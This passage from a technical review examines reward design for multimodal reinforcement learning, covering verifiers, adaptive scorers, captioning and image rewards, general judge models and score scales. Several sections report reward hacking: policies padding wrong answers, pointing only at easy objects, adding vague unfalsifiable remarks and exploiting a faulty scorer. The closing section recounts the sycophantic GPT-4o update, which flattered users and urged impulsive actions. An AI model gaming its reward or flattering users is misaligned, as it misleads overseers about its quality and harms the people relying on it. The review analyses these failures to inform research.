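The length term penalises only wrong responses, and only for being too short. It was added because the model had started to give brief, incomplete answers after training on accuracy. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct response in the group, a shorter wrong response of length $\lambda$ loses $\lambda_{\min}-\lambda$, up to a maximum penalty. The model can avoid this penalty by padding its wrong responses.

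The system subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the scale of each scorer matters. For example, if a verifier scores two answers to one question 0 and 1, their advantages are ±0.5. If a reward model scores two answers to another question 3 and 7, their advantages are ±2. If two answers to a third question get similarity scores of 0.80 and 0.84, their advantages are only ±0.02. Unless a developer rescales the scores, the choice of scorer also determines how much each kind of question counts in training.

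The paper trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 21,192 questions, about three quarters of them verifiable. The table averages the model's results over three mathematics tests and two tests of knowledge across many subjects.

| Reward | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3 | 39.4 |
| Reward model only | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Verifier and reward model | 44.4 | 39.8 |
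| Same, with format | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| Same, with format and length | 45.5 | 39.3 |

The abstract reports relative gains of 16% in mathematics and 9.5% overall, which amount to 6.3 and 3.7 points. Adding the length penalty left the average over all five tests unchanged, because a gain of 2.6 points on one mathematics test offset losses on others.

Using a verifier where possible clearly worked better than using the reward model for everything. The main comparisons do not include a run with the verifier alone, so it is less clear whether the reward model added anything. All five tests also have definite answers, so they can't show whether open-ended responses improved.

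The researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 22-million-parameter model that measures how similar a response is to a reference answer. The results were nearly as good, with an average of 41.9 over the five tests, compared with 43.1 for the larger model.

### An agent that chooses the scorers

A fixed rule for choosing scorers is awkward when a response contains several things to check. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, use a multimodal model to choose them instead. Their system, Argos, takes each question and response, along with a list of available scorers, and selects which to run.

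The policy learns to give coordinates for objects it mentions while reasoning. To check a point labelled "spare tyre", Argos runs an object detector on that label, passes the resulting box to a second model that traces the object's outline, and tests whether the point lies inside that outline. For charts and diagrams, where ordinary detectors do badly, it uses a model trained to point. For an event in a video, another model checks the description against the relevant frames. A further score measures the probability that a larger model assigns to the answer, given the policy's reasoning.

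Argos then combines the scores with a gate:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_A & \text{if } R_A<\tau\\[4pt] \dfrac{w_AR_A+w_GR_G+w_RR_R}{w_A+w_G+w_R} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_A$ is the score for the answer, $R_G$ for locating things and $R_R$ for reasoning. Tan and colleagues set $w_A$, $w_G$ and $\tau$ to 1 and $w_R$ to 0.1. A wrong answer therefore earns 0 however accurate its points are. A correct answer with a reasoning score of 0.9 earns 0.52 if all its points are wrong and nearly 1 if they are all right.

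A policy can get a full location score by pointing only at easy objects, because the score is the share of its points that land on the objects it names, and it chooses which objects to name. In the photograph of the medicine, a response that pointed accurately at the bottle cap and ignored the chart would score as high as one that accurately located ten difficult objects.

#### Results

Argos scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training on all the reported tests of spatial reasoning and visual hallucination. On CounterCurate, which tests relations such as left and right, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 85.3%. Tan and colleagues claim a gain of over 12% on BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks, but the scores they report, 54.4% and 56.0%, differ by 1.6 points.

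Most of the improvement on CounterCurate probably did not come from the extra rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from about 85,000 examples of reasoning with coordinates. In a smaller experiment that started from the same supervised model, rewarding only the answer reached 82.5% on CounterCurate, while using all three rewards reached 81.9%. Averaged over eight tests, though, using all three rewards scored higher, at 53.3 compared with 52.3.

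A separate comparison better supports checking the points. When only the answer earned a reward, the accuracy of the model's points dropped rapidly during training, and so did its performance on questions outside the training set. Neither experiment compares the agent's choice of scorers with a fixed choice for each task, so the value of the "adaptive" part is untested.

#### The theorem about weak scorers

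Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that many weak scorers can guide a policy well. They assume that the estimated score of response $a$ on objective $i$ is

$$\hat R_i(a)=f\big(R_i(a)\big)+\varepsilon_i(a)$$

where $R_i$ is the true quality, $f$ is an increasing function and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error. The errors must be independent, have the same mean and rarely be much larger than a scale $\sigma$. Suppose one response is truly better than another by at least $\delta$ on all $m$ objectives, and let $\delta_f$ be the smallest gap this leaves after applying $f$. The probability that the weighted sum ranks the worse response at least as high is then at most

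$$e^{-mq^2},\qquad\text{where } q=\frac{w_{\min}}{w_{\max}}\cdot\frac{\delta_f}{2\sigma}$$

Averaging cancels independent errors, so this bound shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. For a group of $n$ rollouts, the proof sums the bound over the $n-1$ rollouts other than the top-scoring one.

With a handful of scorers, the result guarantees very little. If $\delta_f=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$ (which covers any errors confined to a range of width 1), three equally weighted scorers give a bound of 0.47 for one pair. Summed over seven rivals, the bound is 3.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Seventeen scorers would bring the sum down to 0.1. The weights in Argos make the bound much weaker, because $w_{\min}/w_{\max}$ is 0.1 and the bound uses its square. With those weights, it would take more than 770 scorers just to bring the sum below 1.

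Independence is also doubtful. Argos uses the same model to judge single frames and longer events, so a blind spot in that model affects both scores. If the errors of $m$ equally noisy scorers have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.3, three scorers leave 53% of the variance of one scorer, and a hundred still leave 31%.

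The assumption of equal means rules out scorers that consistently overrate a certain kind of response, but those are the errors a policy learns to exploit. The theorem also concerns only responses that are worse than another on every objective. When objectives conflict, few responses are, so most are already acceptable by the theorem's standard. In the earlier example of accuracy against brevity, all three answers would be acceptable, including the short, wrong one.

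### Captions: covering more and inventing more

A photo caption can fail by leaving things out or by inventing them. Suppose a reference description contains 12 facts. A short caption makes 5 claims, all true, and covers 4 of the facts. A long one makes 20 claims, of which 14 are true, and covers 10 of the facts. Precision, the share of claims that are true, is 1.00 for the short caption and 0.70 for the long one. Recall, the share of facts covered, is 0.33 for the short caption and 0.83 for the long one. If the two scores are added with equal weight, the long caption scores higher, 1.53 to 1.33, but if precision counts double, the short one does, 2.33 to 2.23.

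BalCapRL, a captioning method from Ye and colleagues at Apple, uses three scores of this kind. A language model splits each caption into separate claims. Precision counts only claims that are true of the image and "pointable", meaning that a person could point to what they describe. Recall is the share of claims in a reference caption that the new caption covers. The third score is the average of ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence, and a caption receives it only if it is between half and twice as long as the reference. BalCapRL then standardises each reward separately, as GDPO does.

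The table compares captioning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures whether a text-only model can answer questions from the caption, and CapArena compares captions head to head. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Method | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
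| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL rewards a caption for helping a text-only model answer questions. Its captions became three times as long, and they were the most useful for answering questions but the least preferred in direct comparisons. BalCapRL improved all three measures, but its gain in usefulness was much smaller than CapRL's.

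Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using equal weights on the three scores.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No writing score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No pointability | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
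| No length gate | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

Without the length gate, captions became shorter than before training. A short caption gives the model fewer chances to make a false claim, and it is probably easier to write well. An upper limit alone did not help, since captions still averaged 80 tokens. The lower limit of half the reference length kept them detailed. Raising the upper limit from two to three times the reference length improved DCScore and CaptionQA slightly but lowered CapArena to −62.7.

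Removing the writing score also disables the gate, because that score is the only reward the gate can withhold. The increase to 375 tokens therefore reflects both changes. Recall made surprisingly little difference. Its apparent effect on CapArena is also uncertain, because the full method scores −12.0 in this comparison but −19.0 in another from the same paper.

The pointability rule had the largest effect. Without it, a caption of three stone blocks included remarks about balance, harmony and the enduring beauty of nature. A verifier has trouble marking such remarks false, so they raised precision without describing anything. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also discourages sensible inferences. For example, "It has recently rained" may be true and useful in a caption of a wet street, but the rule discourages it because nobody can point to recent rain in the image.

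### Generated images

A request for a picture has no single correct answer. One scorer might check whether the requested objects are present in the right number and position, another might read any text in the picture, and a third might rate how attractive it is. For an edit, another scorer can check that the rest of the original image is unchanged.

*APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image model, which is not itself trained. One or more scorers rate the resulting picture, and their ratings become the rewriter's reward. Training uses GRPO when there is one score and GDPO when there are several. In a multi-agent version, one agent chooses which aspects of the request need more detail, others rewrite those aspects, and a last agent assembles the prompt.

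Huang and colleagues report that small open rewriters trailed large proprietary ones by 9% before training, and ranged from 3% behind to 2% ahead after it. The version with several agents did especially well on complicated requests.

Some of their published examples also show how a rewriter can depart from what the user wanted. One user asked for a Shiba Inu dog with a square watermelon body. The trained rewriter turned the dog's head into watermelon as well, with seeds for eyes. It also added relish, lettuce, tomato, melted cheese and a bright kitchen to a request for a photo of a green hot dog. Vague requests need some filling in, so these additions don't prove reward hacking. But a scorer that favours detailed, attractive pictures would reward them whether or not the user wanted them.

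Training the image model directly allows cruder forms of hacking. The model can fill the frame with large text to raise the score from a scorer that reads lettering, or give every picture the same soft light and saturated colours to raise a beauty score. Using several scores helps when a trick that raises one lowers another, as huge lettering would probably lower the beauty score, but not when a trick raises them all. An advantage of training only the rewriter is that a person can read the prompt and see what the rewriter added.

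### Whether one visual skill harms another

Rewards for locating objects and for solving problems from diagrams come from different scorers but update the same model. To test whether the two kinds of task interfere with each other, *One RL to See Them All* trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 60 steps each, one on reasoning tasks, one on perception tasks and one on both. The table averages the results over five reasoning tests and five perception tests. One perception test has separate scores for single and multiple objects, and both count toward the average.

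| Training tasks | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Perception only | 44.3 | 58.9 |
| Both | 46.2 | 59.2 |

Joint training matched the better specialist on both kinds of task, though it used fewer examples of each. The differences are small, and 60 training steps may be too few for a conflict between tasks to develop. With longer training, the 7B model rose from 35.1 to 38.3 on MEGA-Bench, a collection of more than 440 visual tasks.

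The way a model learns a new skill also affects what it forgets. Ye and colleagues tested their captioning models on ten general visual tests. Supervised training on captions lowered the average from 72.6 to 69.8, while BalCapRL left it at 72.7.

All of these tests include images, so they don't show whether visual training makes a model worse at working with text alone. The GLM developers included text-only mathematics, conversation, planning and instruction following in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They say this was meant to preserve the model's language and reasoning abilities, but they don't report results from training without it.

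### When one scorer is faulty

The tasks in the MiniMax experiment all had answers that a rule could check. The GLM report describes a run with a well-tuned scorer for science and mathematics but unreliable scorers for two other kinds of task, general questions about single images and about several images. The model learned to raise its reward on the single-image questions without becoming more accurate, and it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the scorer for multi-image questions.

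After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising, and scores on related tests dropped sharply. The overall score on multimodal tests also fell. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* concludes that a weak scorer in any one domain can ruin the whole training run.

The likely reason is that all the domains share parameters. While a trick is spreading, only some rollouts in a group use it, and GRPO gives the successful ones as large an advantage as it would give correct answers. The update can then encourage the same habit on other questions. In an earlier trial, after more than 500 training iterations, a model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model judges accepted it. A model that learns to give such vague answers may also give them to physics questions.

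The run is good evidence that damage can spread, but it had two faulty scorers, so it doesn't show that one would have been enough to cause this. The report notes that other researchers have sometimes found benefits from random or imperfect rewards. A poor scorer may do little harm in a short run, or when the policy can't easily exploit its errors.

In response, the GLM developers wrote a separate scoring module for each domain and recommended testing such modules on the kinds of answer the model actually gives. They also had the model mark its final answer so that the scorer compares only that part with the reference.

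V-Triune tracks reward, response length and other measures separately for each data source, because an average can hide a failure in one source. This tracking led its developers to stop updating the vision encoder after the encoder's gradients exploded. Tracking reward alone would not catch the GLM failure, because the reward for the exploited tasks was rising. Catching that kind of failure requires a second scorer that the policy has not trained against, or a person who reads some of the answers.

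## Can one reward model judge every task and modality?

The GLM developers wrote a separate scoring module for each domain, which limits the damage from a bad scorer but leaves many scorers to build and test. The alternative is a general reward model, one model trained to score text, images, video and sound. Developers can train it on preference data pooled from every task, which should help most where data is scarce, as it is for sound. They also have only one model to maintain, and the scores at least look comparable because they all come from the same model.

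A judge that is good at comparing text answers may be poor at comparing edited photographs. If one judge scores every task, a flaw such as favoring confident wording affects all of them. A policy that learns to exploit the flaw on one task can then exploit it on the others, whereas separate judges might not all share it.

### Ways to build a judge

The simplest judge is a multimodal model with a scoring head, a small added layer that outputs a number. Other judges write out their reasons before naming the better of two responses. A developer can also give the judge a rubric (a fixed list of criteria) or a free-form criterion describing what a particular user wants. A router is a rule or small model that sends each prompt to one of several specialised judges.

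*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward model designs using the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, and about 200,000 preference pairs. The designs were tested on Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 expert-labelled comparisons in areas such as knowledge, safety and reasoning, and on VL-RewardBench, which covers general questions, visual hallucination and reasoning. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picked the response that the labels favour.

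| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Written critique, then scoring head | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Names the better response without reasoning | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasons at length, then names the better response | 82.2 | 71.4 |

The reasoning judge, R1-Reward, scored far higher than the scoring head on safety (99.6% against 42.9%) and coding (79.6% against 49.3%). But it also had a stage of reinforcement learning that the scoring head did not. Before that stage it scored 72.5% on safety and 64.1% on coding, so the extra training explains much of its lead on safety.

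Zhang and colleagues still chose the scoring head, mainly for speed. It scores eight rollouts in eight passes, while R1-Reward compares two responses at a time, so it had to write a judgement for each of 56 ordered pairs. Their final judge, BaseReward, was trained on 2.8 million pairs and reached 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 72.8%, well behind R1-Reward, although they claim the best result there too in their abstract. Its safety score rose to 81.5%, which suggests that the first scoring head had lacked suitable training examples. Its coding score stayed at 50.3%, and the training data still contained no coding preferences.

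Rubrics make a judge's output easier to check. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-RRM*, trained a judge to compare responses on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety, give a written reason for each, and then name the better response. A developer can then see, for example, that a response lost on accuracy rather than fluency. However, the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict, and the judge still has to weigh the five criteria against one another.

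Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, labelled the training data for this judge without human labellers. A stronger and a weaker model answered each question about an image, video or sound clip, and the two labelling models scored both answers against the rubric. Kong and colleagues generally discarded pairs on which the labelling models disagreed, leaving about 41,000. The method costs little, but it can't remove an error that both labelling models make.

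The finished judge scored 80.2% on a video test and 66.8% on an audio test. Kong and colleagues report that training on all the modalities gave the best overall results and that leaving out any one lowered accuracy across the rest, which directly supports pooling data.

### One judge across nine tasks

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest test of a general judge, a benchmark called Omni-RewardBench. It has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks and five modalities (text, images, video, audio and 3D objects), and each pair comes with a free-form criterion. For the dosing question, the one-sentence answer with the dose and limit would be better under the criterion "the parent must be able to read this at a glance", while the 150-word answer would be better under "explain when to ring a doctor". Three doctoral students labelled every pair, and the benchmark excludes pairs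 on which their preferences conflicted.

Jin and colleagues also trained a judge with a scoring head on 317,000 pairs, 69,000 of which had written criteria. The table compares it with GPT-4o and two narrower judges, HPSv2 for generated images and UnifiedReward for images and video. The figures are percentages and exclude ties, so guessing would give 50%. An audio version of GPT-4o handled the two audio tasks.

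| Responses to compare | GPT-4o | HPSv2 | UnifiedReward | Omni-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 86.9 | 49.2 | 68.6 | 85.8 |
| Answers about images | 75.6 | 55.1 | 59.8 | 72.8 |
| Answers about video | 77.1 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Answers about audio | 71.0 | – | – | 75.5 |
| Generated images | 69.6 | 73.7 | 68.9 | 67.1 |
| Generated video | 73.2 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 72.8 |
| Generated audio | 53.3 | – | – | 66.4 |
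| Generated 3D objects | 77.7 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 77.7 |
| Edited images | 73.9 | 60.9 | 46.9 | 65.7 |

None of these four judges is best at every task. A router that always picked the best one for each task would average 76.5%, compared with 73.7% for Omni-Reward and 73.1% for GPT-4o. That estimate is generous because the router picks judges using the test results.

Generated audio was the weakest area, with an average of 52.6% across the judges that could attempt it, followed by edited images at 58.1%. The audio score may be low partly because all the clips came from one generator, and two clips from the same generator are probably harder to tell apart than clips from different ones.

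On the seven tasks that both models attempted, GPT-4o averaged 67.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.5%, in a harder version of the test that includes ties. Jin and colleagues name Claude as the strongest commercial judge, but GPT-4o's overall average of 64.6% includes two audio tasks that Claude's average leaves out.

#### What the judge gains from mixed data

Jin and colleagues trained the same starting model on parts of the data to see what pooling contributes. These percentages come from the version with ties.

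| Training data | Text answers | Answers about images | Answers about audio | Generated images | Generated video | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 51.9 | 60.5 | 47.4 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
| Text answers | 74.3 | 54.7 | 69.8 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 57.1 |
| Answers about images | 74.5 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 41.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 |
| Generated images and video | 52.3 | 45.8 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
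| Everything | 75.3 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

On each kind of data in the training set, the general judge came within about a point of the judge that specialised in it. Combining the tasks therefore did little to harm or improve the skills that narrower training already provided. The clearest transfer was to audio, which was absent from the training data. Accuracy on answers about audio rose by ten points, and text alone accounted for nearly all of that gain.

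Judging skills seem to fall into two families, one for understanding tasks and one for generation tasks. Training on generated images and video made the judge worse at comparing text answers, and training on answers about images made it worse at comparing generated images. Across many judges, Jin and colleagues found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between tasks that involve understanding text, images or video, and mostly 0.7 to 0.8 between generation tasks. One judge for each family might provide most of the benefit of sharing a judge across tasks.

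The table overstates how much training helped overall. Jin and colleagues set the tie threshold that gave the highest accuracy for judges with a scoring head, whereas the untrained model had to declare ties itself. Training raised the average by 18.7 points with ties included and by 11.5 points without them.

Removing the 69,000 pairs with written criteria lowered the average from 65.4% to 58.7%, a larger drop than their share of the data would suggest. The benchmark supplies a criterion with every pair, so this shows that a judge needs training in following criteria. It does not show that the judge would do worse on ordinary preferences without those pairs.

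#### When a router makes sense

Zhang and colleagues found that adding text preference data improved their multimodal judge, especially on safety and mathematics, but adding multimodal preference data did not improve its accuracy on two text-only benchmarks. Language models without vision did better on those benchmarks after training on the same text data. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate judge for text-only prompts, which Xiaomi already used for its MiMo-VL model.

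Such a router is easy to build because a program can check whether a prompt contains an image. That check doesn't show whether an image prompt is mainly about safety, code or style, where judges also differ. The router also sends each response to just one judge, so there is no second score to offset that judge's errors. Averaging two judges' scores can offset some of these errors, but it requires running both judges. Across three multimodal benchmarks, two judges averaged 81.0% and 78.1% separately and 82.6% together.

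### Harder pairs and human agreement

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on responses from newer models. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing text and images together, and reasoning about visual problems. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Text and images together | Visual reasoning |
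|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | about 80 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |

These scores date from January 2026, and newer models may do better. ImageReward, an older reward model trained on people's choices between images, scored only 54.0% on generated images. A specialist model's lead, like HPSv2's in the Omni-Reward results, may therefore not last as image generators improve.

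On the three tasks that involve generating images, the human annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time. But the way the benchmark was built widens the gap between people and judges. Hu and colleagues first discarded pairs on which almost all of nine models agreed, which removed comparisons that are easy for judges. They then discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which removed comparisons that are hard for people. About half the annotated pairs remained. On an unfiltered sample, people would agree less often and the judges would probably do better.

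The judges also favoured responses that contained images. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports separate results for visual reasoning pairs in which one response is text only and the other includes images. GPT-5 picked the correct response 88% of the time when it was the one with images, but 40% of the time when it was text only. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87% and 72%. A policy trained with either judge as its reward might learn to add images whether or not they helped.

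Judges were up to 12 points less accurate when both responses came from the same model. This is a concern for GRPO, which compares only responses from one policy.

A different benchmark, also called *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tests whether judges can combine several modalities in one question. It has 1,375 pairs, and every question includes text, sound and either an image or a video. One question shows a window sill and plays the sound of a sliding rail, and the answer is that somebody is pulling the window. Models labelled the pairs, and graduate researchers then checked them.

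Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 83.8%. GPT-4o reached 81.9% although it received only another model's written description of the sound. A general judge can therefore work without the audio if the description is good enough. But if the description mentions "a sliding noise" and omits a faint cry for help, the judge can't detect the cry.

### Judging without the image

A judge can't tell whether 7.5 ml or 5 ml is the right dose without reading the chart. Many training pairs are easier because the judge can identify the worse answer from the wording alone.

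Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, call these giveaways unimodal spurious correlations, meaning patterns in the text alone that predict the preferred answer in one dataset but not in others. They trained judges with scoring heads on three datasets of preferences about images, tested each on new pairs from its own dataset, and then repeated this without the images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

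| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| In training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Never | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Judges that never had access to images lost only 1.2 points on average. POVID creates its rejected answers by inserting false details into good answers. These details often describe things the question did not ask about, so a judge can learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. The text-only judges stayed accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so length was not the main cue.

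The shortcuts fail on unfamiliar data. When given images, the ordinary judges averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own datasets and 68.1% on the other two. Li and colleagues found that, on the unfamiliar pairs, the ordinary judges were 39.5 percentage points less accurate where a text-only judge was wrong than where it was right. Some of those pairs may be harder, but such a large gap suggests that the two kinds of judge rely on much of the same evidence.

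#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The remedy is to train two judges side by side, one with images and one without, and use the second to find pairs that text alone can't settle. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the main judge on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss of the text-only judge, the pair's weight in the main judge's training is

$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}$$

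Suppose the main judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.22. If the text-only judge gives that answer 95%, the text-only loss is 0.05 and the pair gets a weight of 0.19. If the text-only judge gives it 20%, the text-only loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.88. The developer discards the text-only judge after training, so the method adds no computation when the main judge is in use.

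Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. However, the method can't add evidence that the dataset lacks. In POVID, the text alone is enough to identify the preferred response in nearly every pair, which leaves few pairs that can train the judge to use the image.

Text shortcuts also complicate the case for pooling data. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on the text-only dataset Olmo-2, and it scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 69.8% when they trained on a large multimodal dataset. Either skill at judging text carries over to images, or many of the benchmark's pairs can be judged from the wording alone. Repeating the test without the images would help distinguish these explanations.

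### Whether an accurate judge trains a better policy

High accuracy on familiar pairs is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. Li and colleagues had a model write 64 answers to each question and used a judge to select one (best-of-N selection). The judge trained on RLHF-V was 87.0% accurate on its own dataset, but its selections scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, where the model scored 43.4 without selection. The POVID judge was 100% accurate on its own dataset but lowered the score on another test, LLaVA-Bench, from 73.3 to 69.6. Retraining the two judges with the reweighting method raised the scores to 44.5 on MM-Vet and 73.8 on LLaVA-Bench.

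Benchmarks built from varied questions seem to predict more. Chan and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.94 with the results of using that judge to choose among responses to similar questions. For unfamiliar questions, the correlation was 0.72, so accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in results. Hu and colleagues also report strong correlations with best-of-N results on four other tests.

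Best-of-N selection tests a reward model less severely than reinforcement learning does, because the policy stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, the policy shifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates. A benchmark score may not reveal this risk, because a reward model with random errors can have the same score as one whose errors all favour a particular phrase.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, using different rewards on the same prompts. MathVista tests mathematics with images, and the benchmarks in the other two columns test conversation.

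| Reward | MathVista | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 82.3 | 48.4 |
| Match with the known answer | 63.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.4 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 |
| Known answer and BaseReward | 64.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

BaseReward produced a better policy than R1-Reward on seven of nine measures, including both conversation tests. R1-Reward's policy was slightly ahead on MathVista and on MMBench, a general test, although Zhang and colleagues say BaseReward was superior on all nine. BaseReward leads R1-Reward by ten points on VL-RewardBench but trails it by nine on Multimodal RewardBench, so only VL-RewardBench would have correctly predicted which reward model produced the better policy overall.

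Both judges were about 83% accurate on the mathematics pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, yet training on either one alone lowered the policy's MathVista score by less than a point, which could be noise. Training on a simple check against the known answer did improve mathematics, and combining that check with the judge gave the best results on all three tests. Even a good general judge is therefore more useful alongside verifiers than in place of them.

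Testing a judge on pairs also differs from how GRPO uses it, which is to score a whole group of responses. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right about 90% of pairs would place the best of eight responses above the other seven only 48% of the time. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces benchmarks for this harder task of judging whole groups. For the image benchmark, people ranked eight responses to each of 240 prompts, so a developer can check the judge's whole ordering as well as its choices between pairs.

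### Whether a score means the same on every task

A general judge might give a caption 8 and a mathematical proof 3. It is tempting to conclude that the caption is better of its kind, but the usual training does not justify this. Suppose somebody adds a number $c(x)$, which can be different for every prompt $x$, to all the scores for that prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

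$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The added number cancels, so subtracting 10 points from every caption's score would fit the data equally well, even though captions would then score below proofs. Comparisons within a prompt determine the order of the responses and the gaps between their scores, but not how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another. A trained network still gives each prompt a particular offset, but that offset comes from the starting model and the details of training, not from anyone's preferences.

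The gaps also can't be used to compare quality across tasks, because they reflect how many people prefer a response, not how much better it is. A gap of 2.9 means that about 95% of people would choose the first response, and a gap of 0.4 means that about 60% would. Nearly everyone may prefer a poster without a small spelling mistake to the same poster with it, while readers split over two very different stories. The pair of posters then gets the larger gap, although the difference between them matters less. If a judge ranks every training pair correctly, as on POVID, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so their size also depends on when training stops.

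GRPO avoids the first problem because subtracting the group's mean removes $c(x)$. A router can therefore use judges with different scales, as long as it sends all the rollouts for a prompt to the same judge. The offset still matters for a gate with a fixed threshold, since a threshold of 5 might pass nearly every caption and reject nearly every proof. It also matters for a limit on average cost, or for a method such as SAW that sets weights from average scores.

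Zhang and colleagues' combined reward has this weakness. A response that matches the known answer gets 1, and any other response gets $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is its score from BaseReward. Two wrong answers with scores of 1 and 0 would receive 0.73 and 0.50. If BaseReward happened to score every response to that prompt 4 points higher, they would receive 0.99 and 0.98, almost as much as a correct answer. GRPO's standardisation would undo most of the effect within the group, but an algorithm that used the rewards directly would barely favour correct answers over wrong ones.

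Models often judge responses less reliably when they score each one separately than when they compare them, although separate scores seem to offer a common scale. On Chan and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 83.8% accurate when it compared two responses and 71.9% accurate when it scored them separately. Tied scores count as errors, which may explain part of the gap, and a few models did better with separate scores. Models also use scoring scales differently, so Chan and colleagues combined the models' rankings, not their scores, when they built the benchmark.

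Another idea is to push scores towards zero during training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty of $\lambda\,(r_w+r_l)^2$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, but accuracy generally fell as $\lambda$ increased. Even if accuracy had not fallen, the penalty would not have made scores comparable, because it pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless.

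A shared scale needs labels that mean the same thing for every prompt. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF do this for one objective by setting its zero point. Annotators for Multimodal RewardBench 2 rated how faithfully each generated response followed its instructions, from 0 (major deviations) to 3 (full match). A judge trained on such ratings could give comparable faithfulness scores to a caption and an edited photograph if annotators were equally strict with both.

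## What happens to objectives the reward measures badly or leaves out?

A shared scale helps only with qualities that somebody has chosen to score. In the dosing example, no scorer checks whether the reply is frank with a parent who has already given too much medicine. Training can still change how frank the replies are, because each update changes the whole policy. ChatGPT changed in a similar way in April 2025, when an update made it more sycophantic.

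### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

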